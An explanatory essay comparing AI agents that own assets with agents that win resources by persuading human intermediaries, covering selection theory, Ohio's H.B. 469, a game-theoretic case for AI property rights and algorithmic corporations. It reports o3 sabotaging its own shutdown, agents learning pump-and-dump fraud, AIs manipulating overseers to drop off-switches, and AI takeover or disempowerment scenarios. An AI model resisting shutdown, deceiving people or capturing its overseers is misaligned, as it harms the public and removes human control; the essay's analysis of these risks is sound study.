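# Is AI selected for recruiting humans more dangerous than AI that owns assets outright?

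## Two routes to resources, and the two sides of the argument

AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. They need resources such as rented computers, and larger tasks may also require paid data, other software services, or people to do physical work. US law does not let an AI own property, and four states have banned AI legal personhood by statute, as AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) recounts. People who study this disagree about whether keeping AI from owning property makes it safer.

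Two agents might each run on a rented server. The first holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. It sells small jobs online, takes payment into the wallet, and pays the hosting company every month without anyone's approval. The second has no wallet or account. A person has to enter a card number for it each month, and if that person loses interest, the server shuts down.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the two kinds of agent at neighbouring levels on a scale of independence. At the lower level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and can end the agent by revoking them. One level up, the agent controls its own funds and earns at least as much as it spends on computing, tools and fees. The hosting company can still switch off the machine, however much money the agent has. This makes the host a chokepoint, a step that an activity cannot avoid and at which others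 can see it or stop it. The sponsored agent has a second chokepoint, its sponsor, and the two sides disagree about how effective a safeguard that person is.

### Owning, controlling and benefiting

Owning an asset means holding a title to it that a court will enforce. This requires legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties, which people and companies have. Controlling an asset means being able to decide what happens to it. Whoever holds the key to a Bitcoin wallet can spend the Bitcoin, even without legal title to it. An agent can also benefit from an asset without owning or controlling it, as the second agent does with the cardholder's money.

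An AI can control property that a human owns. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines an AI called Amer that manages property on behalf of a boy named Christopher, for purposes that a man named Brad set in advance. Christopher owns the property, but Amer makes the economic decisions, and some of the money keeps Amer running. Formally this is ordinary delegation, but the line between managing someone else's property and having one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice".

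"Outright ownership" here means that an AI either holds assets in its own name or controls them with no human able to refuse a transaction. An ownership ban is a rule that no AI may hold property, accounts or title. Such a ban covers title directly, but it covers control only if somebody checks who holds the keys. It doesn't cover benefit, because people could still spend their own money on an AI.

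Control of money also gives an AI less autonomy than it might seem to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, disputes some companies' claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval, but it does not make the agent smarter, and system administrators can still shut down the servers.

A human intermediary is a person who holds assets or acts for an AI. A paid intermediary need not believe anything in particular about the AI, and stops helping when the payments stop. A persuaded intermediary helps because the AI's messages have convinced them that it deserves help or will make them rich, or because they have grown fond of it. An unaware intermediary thinks the client is a person or an ordinary company.

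A ban on AI ownership, if it works, changes which kinds of human helper an AI can get. An agent with no money can hire someone only if that person takes a cut of what the agent earns through the person's own account. Otherwise it has to start with someone it has persuaded or someone who helps it unknowingly. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through messages, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses.

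### How selection could act on AI

Selection would be enough for either side of the argument, even if no AI plots to get rich. In selection, people or other programs keep, copy or imitate the variants of an AI that do better, so the traits of those variants become common. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the main source of the idea that selection might shape AI for the worse.

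Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, borrows three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: the individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Retention does not require reproduction, since a firm that imitates a rival's product or reuses its own old training data carries traits forward just as well. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, in the biologist's sense of behaviour that spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others, with no intention needed. Competition between companies and between states may make selection a stronger influence on AI than the wishes of its designers. The traits he expects to spread include merely appearing useful to the user and being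 hard to switch off. An AI embedded in daily operations is more likely to still be in use next year than one that is easy to deactivate.

What people copy varies, and so does who does the choosing. A developer copies a model, the trained network itself, when it keeps one version and builds the next from much the same data. Few organisations make that choice and they make it slowly. Agent set-ups, meaning the instructions, tools and accounts wrapped around a model, are cheap to copy and anyone can do it. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a project, Spore.fun, built to have selection of this kind. An agent can produce two offspring once the valuation of its crypto token reaches a set threshold. If the valuation falls too low the agent "dies", and whatever is left in its wallet goes back to its parent. (A token is worth what people will pay for it, so these agents have their own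 wallets and still live or die by whether buyers like them. That will matter below.)

Personas, the characters a model plays in conversation, can spread when users post the text that brings them about. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to personas, argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona may be sincerely kind even though the pattern behind it harms users as it spreads. A pattern that depends on one long relationship does badly if it ruins the person, but one that only needs its user to post a manifesto can still spread if the user is ruined afterward. If the same were true of money, an agent that lives off one patron for years would do best when that patron stays healthy and solvent, while an agent that needs a single transfer from each of many strangers would have no such reason to avoid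 harming them.

Selection does not always push in one direction, even in a system designed to produce it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a simulation of simple rule-following programs that paid for rented servers from their own Bitcoin wallets and passed on a "caution" trait. The less cautious programs reproduced about 50% faster while income was coming in, yet by day 450 the low-caution and high-caution groups had nearly equal shares of the population.

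The main objection to Hendrycks is that people select which AIs succeed. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they consider these a minimal test that both a dog breeder's kennel and a wolf pack would pass. Human designers look ahead, make large deliberate changes, and favour the traits they want, which could include docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and they see no reason why fierce competition among breeders should produce fierce animals. They agree, however, that AIs reproducing "feral", without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

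Three scientists, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, think the comparison with animals is too comforting. Animal breeders selected traits that had no bearing on human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of their work by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry is a professor. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the trio as saying that companies may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement. Boudry replies that people are still breeding these systems for traits that people value, much as tobacco companies design cigarettes to be as appealing as possible. The harm from cigarettes comes from the companies' motives, not from blind evolution.

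That seems a fair reply to fears that AI will develop a lust for dominance, but it supports the concern about persuasion. Opponents of a ban worry about an AI that people keep because it is good at being liked, and such an AI can arise under full domestication. Boudry even describes current systems as obedient and helpful to the point of sycophancy.

Boudry makes a sharper version of the objection in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, so no feedback loop could select for deception. This is plausible for a chatbot whose developer pays the bills, but much less so for an agent that stays online only while some person keeps paying, because its survival depends directly on what that person believes. By Boudry's own test, an ownership ban might therefore create the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing,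 though Boudry does not draw this conclusion. It is unknown how strong the loop would have to be to matter. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a measurable test of when a deployed system can evolve, which regulators would need to act on any of this.

### The argument for relying on intermediaries

The first view is that an AI which has to work through people is safer than one which does not. No one author sets it out in full. Pieced together from several, it runs:

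1. An AI that can own nothing has to get its resources through a person or company that can.
2. That person is visible. They have a name, an address and a bank account.
3. They can refuse.
4. They can talk, to the police or a journalist or a friend.
5. Courts can punish them.
6. So every sizeable use of resources by an AI passes a chokepoint with a human being at it, and harm is less likely to happen or to go far.

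Premises 2 and 3 have the most developed support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical system that attaches every obligation to a legal person. Its registry would not accept an agent with ambiguous ownership. An agent no longer tied to its principal, the person it acts for, would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and could then not pass any boundary within the system. Hendrycks also supports this side, perhaps unintentionally, by arguing that selfish humans depend heavily on other humans to get anything done and that AIs might eventually escape that constraint. A ban on AIs owning property would keep them dependent on humans for longer.

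Premise 4 comes from the general experience that conspiracies tend to leak, and none of these authors argues for it. How often accomplices come forward is an empirical question.

Premise 5 is harder to defend. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that nobody can sue an AI that lacks personhood, while its owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. The owner then keeps the gains while third parties bear the risk. Holding a human liable also fails when no human sponsor can be found. Some legal scholars would instead give the AI assets that a court can take away. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps". AIs could use property through these entities, and others could sue the entities without reaching the users' own belongings. Qu and colleagues see some use in limited legal status of that sort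 but warn that full personhood could shield whoever launched the agent.

The larger weakness is that premises 3, 4 and 5 assume the intermediary judges independently of the AI. A person working for pay probably does. A persuaded person can refuse or talk but is less inclined to, and may accept the risk of punishment for the sake of a cause. An unaware person doesn't know there is anything to refuse or report, and a court may find that they did nothing wrong.

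### The argument against a ban

The opposing view is also assembled from parts, and nobody in this literature has yet made the case for one of the parts.

1. Agents differ in how well they persuade people, and people keep and copy the agents that bring in resources.
2. A ban closes off earning and holding money directly. Getting people to pay remains, so persuasive agents gain ground on the others.
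3. Persuasion generalizes. Whatever gets a patron to pay also works on people in other positions.
4. Those people include the ones who enforce the ban, and the overseers of AI: the people or systems responsible for checking, correcting or stopping it.
5. So a ban tends to leave behind AI that is suited to capture, the state in which someone meant to check an AI serves its interests instead.

The first premise is Hendrycks's. The closest support for the second is a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that any imperfect attempt to control how AI reproduces will select most strongly for traits that escape the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *Persona Parasitology* predicts the same of attempts to suppress spreading personas. But the warning is about controlling reproduction, which is different from controlling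 property. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also call for centralized and complete human control, the opposite of what opponents of a ban want. One could accept their biology and conclude that a leaky ban should be tightened.

Premise 3 is the only one without a source. Generalization means that a trait learned in one setting carries over to settings the training did not cover, and experiments that train models to win people over do show changes in behaviour. But coaxing twenty dollars from a lonely user is very different from getting an auditor to sign off on a false account. The auditor has training, colleagues and usually a procedure designed to guard against deception. Skill at the first task might carry over only weakly to the second, and if so the argument is much weaker.

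Hendrycks comes closest to premise 4, expecting power-seeking agents to manipulate their overseers into delegating more freedom and to convince them that an easily accessible off-switch is a needless liability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that deception "creates leverage over humans", which can expand what an AI can do, including copying itself.

It is also doubtful that an AI allowed to own assets would depend less on persuasion, which is an unstated premise of the argument. A trading agent needs customers, and the Spore.fun agents have wallets but still depend on the enthusiasm of token buyers. Qu and colleagues expect that self-funding agents could also hire humans for physical work, some of it illegal. AI Frontiers grants that property rights might help a rogue AI accumulate wealth and political power, but adds that a sufficiently powerful one might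 do so without any legal status. A rich agent could pay for lobbyists or bribes. The comparison is therefore between AI that influences people mainly by talking to them and AI that can also pay them.

### A worked example

A made-up example shows what selection would and would not do. It starts with 990 "traders", agents that get resources by buying and selling, and 10 "persuaders", agents that get them by talking people into helping. Each round, the number of each kind multiplies by a fixed factor.

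If traders multiply by *a* each round and persuaders by *b*, the ratio of persuaders to traders after *n* rounds is (10/990) × (*b*/*a*)^*n*. Persuaders make up half the population when that ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(*b*/*a*) rounds.

| Rule | Traders' factor | Persuaders' factor | Persuaders reach half | Population at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership allowed | 1.3 | 1.1 | Never | (After 23 rounds: about 413,000 traders, 90 persuaders) |
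| Ban | 0.9 | 1.1 | After about 23 rounds | About 88 traders, 90 persuaders |
| Strict ban | 0.7 | 0.95 | After about 15 rounds | About 5 of each |

A ban on ownership can make the mix of agents worse, by raising the share of persuaders, while shrinking the total. With ownership allowed, persuaders increase in number but fall to about 0.02% of the population. Under the ban, they reach half the population, by which time the total has dropped from 1,000 to fewer than 180. Under the strict ban, they reach half sooner, and about ten agents are left in all.

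The first two rows end with the same number of persuaders, about 90, because the persuaders' factor is 1.1 in both. The ban removed traders without adding persuaders. Opponents of a ban are therefore right only if the mix of persuaders and traders itself matters, or if the ban raises the persuaders' factor. Either is possible. If new developers imitate whatever they see surviving, the mix determines what they imitate. And with the traders gone, persuaders may find more people with money and attention to spare.

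The persuaders' share rises whenever their factor is higher than the traders', but their number rises only if their factor is above 1. Under the ordinary ban their factor is 1.1, so the population recovers, and by round 48 there are about 970 persuaders and 6 traders. Under the strict ban both kinds keep shrinking towards zero. If the persuaders' factor under the ordinary ban were 0.95 instead, they would need about 85 rounds to draw level with the traders, by which time less than one agent of either kind would be left. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether persuasion alone can cover an agent's upkeep once a ban is in force. The example also assumes that no trader learns to persuade and that no agent does both, which is unlikely to be true of real agents.

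### Four senses of "more dangerous"

The two sides often mean different things by danger. One AI may be more dangerous than another because it is more likely to cause harm, or because the harm would be larger, take longer to notice, or be harder to undo.

In the example, the strict ban probably does best on likelihood because hardly any agents remain. Whether it also does best on size is less clear. A trader's losses may be limited to the money it controls, though with 413,000 traders the total could be very large. A persuader may control nothing and still do great harm if the one person it wins over runs a power grid or sits on a regulator's board.

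Some intermediaries make the harm easier to notice than others. A paid helper leaves a trail of payments. A persuaded helper sends their own money from their own account, which looks to a bank like any other customer's spending. An agent with its own wallet on a public blockchain may be easier to trace than either, provided investigators know which wallet is the agent's.

Harm to finances is easier to undo when an AI works through human intermediaries, because a court can freeze a person's bank account, while Qu and colleagues observe that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. Persuasion is harder to reverse, because no court can order a person to stop believing something, and an official who has come to trust an AI may have changed the rules before anyone objects. Müller and colleagues put most weight on whether harm can be undone. They invoke the precautionary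 principle, under which a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" justifies action before the science is certain. Boudry replies that precaution also has victims, since a ban forgoes whatever good the banned thing would have done. The principle also does not settle whether AIs should be allowed to own property. A legislature can repeal a ban, though AI Frontiers warns that such laws are difficult to undo once passed. Taking property back from AIs that have creditors and human employees might well be harder.

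## Ohio's bill against AI property, and the proposal to allow it

In September 2025 Thad Claggett, a member of the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced a bill that would ban AI from owning property, because he wants a human to answer for whatever an AI does. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, proposes instead that capable AIs should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue. Salib and Goldstein want an AI to have something of its own that a court could take away.

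### What the bill would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has one section of definitions followed by eleven of rules. It defines AI as any system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", and an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates such a system.

| Section | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| 1357.02 | Declares AI systems nonsentient and denies them any form of legal personhood |
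| 1357.03 | Voids marriages and similar unions with an AI |
| 1357.04 | Bars AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company |
| 1357.05 | Denies AI title to property, financial accounts and digital assets, and attributes those assets to a person |
| 1357.06 | Makes the owner or user responsible for harm, and developers liable for defects |
| 1357.07 | Requires owners to supervise any AI that could affect welfare, property or public safety |
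| 1357.08 | Voids any attempt to hold the AI itself liable |
| 1357.09–10 | Require safety mechanisms, and deny a defence to anyone who merely labels an AI "aligned" |
| 1357.11 | Limits when a parent company has to pay |
| 1357.12 | Requires owners or developers to report serious incidents |

Section 1357.05 matters most to the dispute about intermediaries. It attributes every asset that an AI generates or manages, or that is "otherwise associated with" it, to the person responsible for the AI's "development, deployment, or operation". A different person can be responsible for each. If a programmer publishes a model, a student runs it as an agent, a hosting company keeps the server going and the agent earns $10,000, the bill has no rule for which of them owns the money.

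The clause may also be too broad. In the case of Amer, the imagined AI that manages a boy's property, a literal reading would give that property to whoever deployed Amer. A court would probably avoid that result, but the deployer could use the wording to argue for it.

The bill covers who legally owns assets but does little about who controls them. It does not make it an offence to give an AI agent the key to a wallet, and it does not provide for inspectors to check whether anyone has done so. If only the agent has the key, the law would make a person the owner of money that they cannot spend and a court cannot easily seize.

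### Status in Ohio and elsewhere

The bill has stalled. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, the Technology and Innovation Committee heard Claggett on 21 October 2025, two supporters on 4 November, and one opponent and two neutral witnesses on 13 November. It had held no further hearing by July 2026. In *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported on 9 November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and probably would not pass any before the lawmakers' December deadline. Unpassed bills lapse when the two-year General Assembly ends, so a sponsor would have to reintroduce this one in 2027.

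The property clause doesn't seem to have held up the bill. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes complaints about other parts, and nobody in it argues that an AI should be able to own anything. TechNet, a trade association whose members include leading AI firms, called the liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, pointed out that the definition of AI would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

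Four states have already banned AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, in 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, and Tennessee has since enacted its own ban. Kentucky may be next. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

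Ohio's bill would mostly confirm existing law, and no AI would lose a bank account if it passed. No US court now treats an AI as a person, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI, like any other software, belongs by default to whoever created it.

In 2015 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that existing company law already allows something close to AI ownership. A person could set up a limited liability company, bind it through its operating agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave the company. Section 1357.04's bar on AI managers would probably close that route in Ohio. Denying AI legal personhood might not be enough on its own, because the company is the legal person and the program only runs it.

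### The owner as intermediary

A man in Columbus who opens a brokerage account and makes whatever trades an AI agent recommends each morning breaks no rule in H.B. 469. He holds the title, pays the taxes, and could refuse any trade. A rule against this would be hard to write, because from the outside he looks like someone following an investment newsletter. The same is true of a company director who signs whatever an AI drafts. An ownership ban therefore leaves the AI's influence over the money intact but adds a person who can refuse.

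The bill relies on liability to make that person say no, but whether they will depends on how much they have to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, and the owner could cut that to 0.2% by spending $3,000 a year on supervision. Supervision is worth buying for an owner who could pay the full million, because it saves them $8,000 a year in expected damages. An owner with only $50,000 can't lose more than that, so supervision saves them $400. On these figures, liability gives anyone with less than $375,000 no financial reason to buy supervision. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, meaning that a court can rule against them but cannot collect.

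An owner's devotion to the AI weakens liability in a different way. A wealthy owner who trusts the AI completely may think the danger is a tenth of what it is, and so expect the same $3,000 to save only $800. Much of what the owner knows about the risk may come from the AI itself. No damages a court could realistically award would deter an owner willing to take the loss for the AI's sake.

The bill addresses owners who simply obey their AI. Under section 1357.07, a failure to supervise may count as negligence, so "the AI told me to" would make the owner's position worse. Evans reports that this is much of the point for Claggett, who wants courts to find that a human transgressed and "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Negligence leads to damages, though, and an owner with no money still can't pay them. Section 1357.11 lets a victim pursue the parent company behind a deliberately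 underfunded shell, but it doesn't help when the owner is a poor individual.

Compulsory insurance would do more, because an insurer can pay claims, charges more for a riskier agent, and has no emotional attachment to it. H.B. 469 doesn't require such insurance. Prison can also deter people who have no money to lose, if prosecutors can prove what the intermediary knew.

Holding only the owner liable may not be enough, even if the owner is careful and solvent. *How to Count AIs* compares this approach to a law that holds Wal-Mart, but never the employee, liable for an employee's murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should pay if it ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it. Usually, though, it could not have known about the crime in advance, while the employee could have prevented it simply by not committing it. The paper argues that AI agents will often be in the employee's position. An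 owner who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of having an agent, so the law needs a way to give the agent itself a reason to behave.

That argument assumes that the threat of legal loss can influence an AI's behaviour as it does an employee's. The comparison is much weaker if a developer can retrain or switch off a badly behaved agent.

### The case for giving AIs property

Salib and Goldstein have in mind an AI of about human ability that plans strategically and has goals different from its owner's. They call this "moderate power". People can reliably control a low-power AI regardless of its goals, while a high-power AI could reliably defeat humanity. They classify today's systems as low-power.

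They model the relationship as a game between humans and AIs in which each player can attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI "attack" is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
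| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking gives the AI more either way, and by symmetry the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Any payoffs ranked in the same order lead both sides to attack.

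Punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear from a fine or a ban. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein test this by letting humans exploit the AI's labour but treat it somewhat better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Both sides then prefer this to fighting, but the arrangement is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it over leaving it alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right whenever it became expensive.

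Contracts are different because both parties gain. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and the deal is worth 3 to each side. Without a court to enforce it, each side does better by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, so the deal never happens. If either side can sue, both keep their promises. The AI also needs property rights, or anyone could take its computing time afterwards. And it needs the right to sue for wrongful damage, or people could extort good terms by threatening to destroy it.

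Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that they ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, that means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year. Any risk that the trading will stop has the same effect as discounting. A model with a 50% chance of being replaced within a year falls far short of the threshold, so on these numbers it would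 gain more from attacking.

One reply is that the value of each trade could grow over time, which would offset the discounting, and that the figures 3 and 5,000 are only placeholders. Another is that the proposed rights would make replacement less likely, because an AI could sue over its destruction. The result still depends on how long an AI can expect to keep trading, and developers currently retire models quickly.

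The new game doesn't guarantee peace either. It is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice if the other side cooperates, but attacking is best if the other side is about to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but argue that passing the law would itself signal that people mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence from human affairs, including a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is suggestive, but both sides in such studies are human, and humans can't copy themselves as AI can.

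The more practical part of the proposal is that owning property would make AIs easier to punish. An AI with $2 million can lose $20,000 for a small offence and everything for a serious one, or lose its licence to do certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would set penalties by how much an offence helped the AI gain power, since many such offences would cause no immediate harm. They would ban AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and would require them to disclose how they use their computing power. They also oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce or to keep their affairs private. Section 1357.08 of the Ohio bill, which voids any attempt to hold an AI liable, would rule out all of these penalties.

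### Would rights make a safe AI dangerous?

The obvious objection is that owning property would give an AI power. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make things worse in one case, where an AI of moderate power uses its property to become so strong that it no longer fears or needs people. People might have won an early fight against it but would certainly lose a later one.

They think this case is rarer than it sounds. The model assumes that conflict with a moderate-power AI is practically certain if the AI has no rights, so granting rights can only delay or prevent conflict. Anyone who thinks careful training or monitoring could keep such an AI in check will reject that assumption.

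One objection to allowing AI property is that a currently harmless AI could become dangerous if it had money. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI was never really low-power, because a reasonably capable AI without rights could already try to gain power by "persuading humans to help it", by making promises, or by copying itself across the internet. This supports opponents of a ban, who say that an AI barred from owning property can still persuade people. But the reply works only if persuasion is nearly as good a way of getting resources as ownership. If persuasion is much slower, or if most people refuse, a ban could keep many AIs harmless that property rights would make dangerous. Salib and Goldstein offer no evidence that persuasion works nearly as well, and a two-player game cannot supply any, because it includes no individual people for an AI to win over.

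### A corporation that AIs run

Salib and Goldstein, with the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, have since proposed a more cautious arrangement. *How to Count AIs* describes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs manage.

It addresses the problem of working out who did what, which neither Ohio's bill nor the two-player game deals with. Its hypothetical example is a household AI whose owner agrees to let it speed up the internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and the home ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

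Under the proposal, an A-corp would work like this:

1. Identified people register as its owners, and any change of ownership goes on a public record.
2. The owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to a certain amount.
4. No contract or payment counts as the A-corp's unless it carries the certificate.
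5. Anyone the A-corp harms can sue it and collect from its assets, and can also sue the owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The people in this scheme are still intermediaries, but nobody approves each transaction, so most of the power to refuse is gone. The scheme still has a name on a register and a pool of money that a court can reach. The owner has a financial reason to take part, and the AI doesn't have to keep persuading them. In Ohio, section 1357.04 would void the manager's appointment.

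An A-corp could be as judgment-proof as a person. If it holds $50,000 and can do $1 million of damage, it has the same weak reason to be careful as the owner with $50,000. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would help too, and would probably be easier to require of a registered company than of everyone who uses an AI.

Another risk is that an AI, or a criminal using one, could find a figurehead willing to lend a name for a share of the profits and ask no questions. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that companies run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime and that the law should ban them. LoPucki worried, among other things, that they would register wherever the rules are weakest. *How to Count AIs* answers that regulators could require A-corp status at chokepoints such as access to US markets and computing power. Like almost every other proposal for controlling AI agents,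 this depends on the companies that rent out computers cooperating.

### What AI wealth could do

One danger of outright ownership is compound growth, which doesn't require an attack. A human fortune tends to shrink over time because its owner spends some of it, pays tax on it, and eventually dies and divides it among heirs. An AI could reinvest nearly everything for as long as it runs. Suppose that AIs begin with a thousandth of all wealth, and that the rest grows at 3% a year. If the AIs earn 8%, they will own half of all wealth in about 146 years, without any person having to agree to it. If they earn 30%, it will take about 30 years.

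A legislature can tax such fortunes or cap them, and returns usually fall as a fortune grows. Money also compounds in an account that an AI manages in a human's name, but the human can withdraw it and will eventually die. A ban on AI property therefore slows compounding only to the extent that these intermediaries spend the money on themselves or change their minds.

Speed favours the AI more clearly, because an agent can send money through a hundred wallets before a lawyer has read the complaint. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too fast, and banks can delay large transfers, so the law could require similar pauses for accounts that AIs control. A human intermediary adds a pause without any new law, as long as they read what they approve.

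Copies are a problem for any cap on wealth, because a thousand agents could each stay just below a limit of $1 million while acting together as a single owner with nearly $1 billion. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as one player because they think copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker.

It isn't clear that real copies would cooperate. *How to Count AIs* discusses experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy, resistance rose among the models that already resisted. The paper takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the models may just have been responding to a dramatic prompt. A-corps would at least give regulators a unit to count,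 though they could still collude as human companies do.

The broadest danger is an economy that no longer needs people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people become less able to push back by striking, boycotting or voting. Economic power also shapes culture and politics, so losing influence in one area leads to losses in the others. This could happen without any AI plotting against people, and the loss of influence could become irreversible.

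Salib and Goldstein's best response is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose an AI's only goal is to find prime numbers, and it never has enough computer chips. It could use robots to maintain its servers better than people can, but the chips needed to control the robots would be more useful for finding primes, so it hires people and gives them something like vaccine formulas in return. Hiring people can remain worthwhile however capable the AI becomes, unless it is short of something people need to live. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

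The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't depend on AIs legally owning anything. Firms with human shareholders can replace their workers with AI as easily under H.B. 469 as without it. But if human labour does lose most of its value, ownership would be one of the few economic claims people had left, and a ban would reserve it for humans. This seems to be the strongest argument for Ohio's approach, although Claggett doesn't make it. Its weakness is that shares are unevenly distributed, and that an owner who always follows an AI's advice has a claim to the income but little influence over the economy.

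### What ownership selects for

If a ban tends to favour AIs that people like, allowing ownership should favour AIs that are good at keeping and increasing their assets. *How to Count AIs* relies on this effect. An A-corp whose managers give power to AIs with other goals will waste its money, run out of computing power and "die". The surviving A-corps will be those whose AIs delegate carefully, audit one another and pursue a consistent set of goals. The authors welcome this, because an organisation with consistent goals responds predictably to fines.

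An organisation like that would also be a formidable opponent. This kind of selection rewards consistency whatever the goals are, and a well-run A-corp with bad goals is more dangerous than a badly run one. The authors acknowledge that lists of AI risks usually include the drive to acquire resources, but they reply that courts can influence an AI that needs resources by threatening to take them.

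How far such AIs would obey the law depends on enforcement. A fraud that earns $100,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $500,000 penalty is profitable on average, so over many rounds the A-corps that commit it would outgrow those that don't. *How to Count AIs* cites some evidence of this kind of behaviour, from work by David Byrd in which AI agents that learned to trade stocks arrived at pump-and-dump schemes without being asked to. A trader running such a scheme misleads other buyers by driving up a stock's price, then sells to them, so AIs that own assets can still profit from deceiving people. Under ownership, though, the targets are mostly market counterparties, who expect the other side to be self-interested, whereas under a ban they include the AI's own supporters.

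Ownership also gives an A-corp a reason to weaken enforcement, since one that expects to pay large fines would gain from a less active regulator. Salib and Goldstein's rule against spending on political influence is meant to prevent this, and the certificates would help to enforce it. A political donation from an A-corp would carry its certificate and could be traced to its registered owners. But if an AI persuades a person to donate, the public record would show an ordinary citizen supporting a candidate.

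## Agents with wallets: one that had money and several that asked for it

In 2026 several people gave AI agents money, or told them to get some, and published what happened. One agent started with $50,000. The others had a few dollars, someone else's payment card or nothing. The difference between the first agent and the others is roughly the one a law against AI property would make, though nobody was testing such a law.

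### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran an agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, open-source software for building AI agents. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash, he says he gave it a wallet with $50,000 of cryptocurrency, a Twitter account and access to trading software, and told it to have fun. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a trade-press report, instead gives the goal as turning the $50,000 into $1 million.

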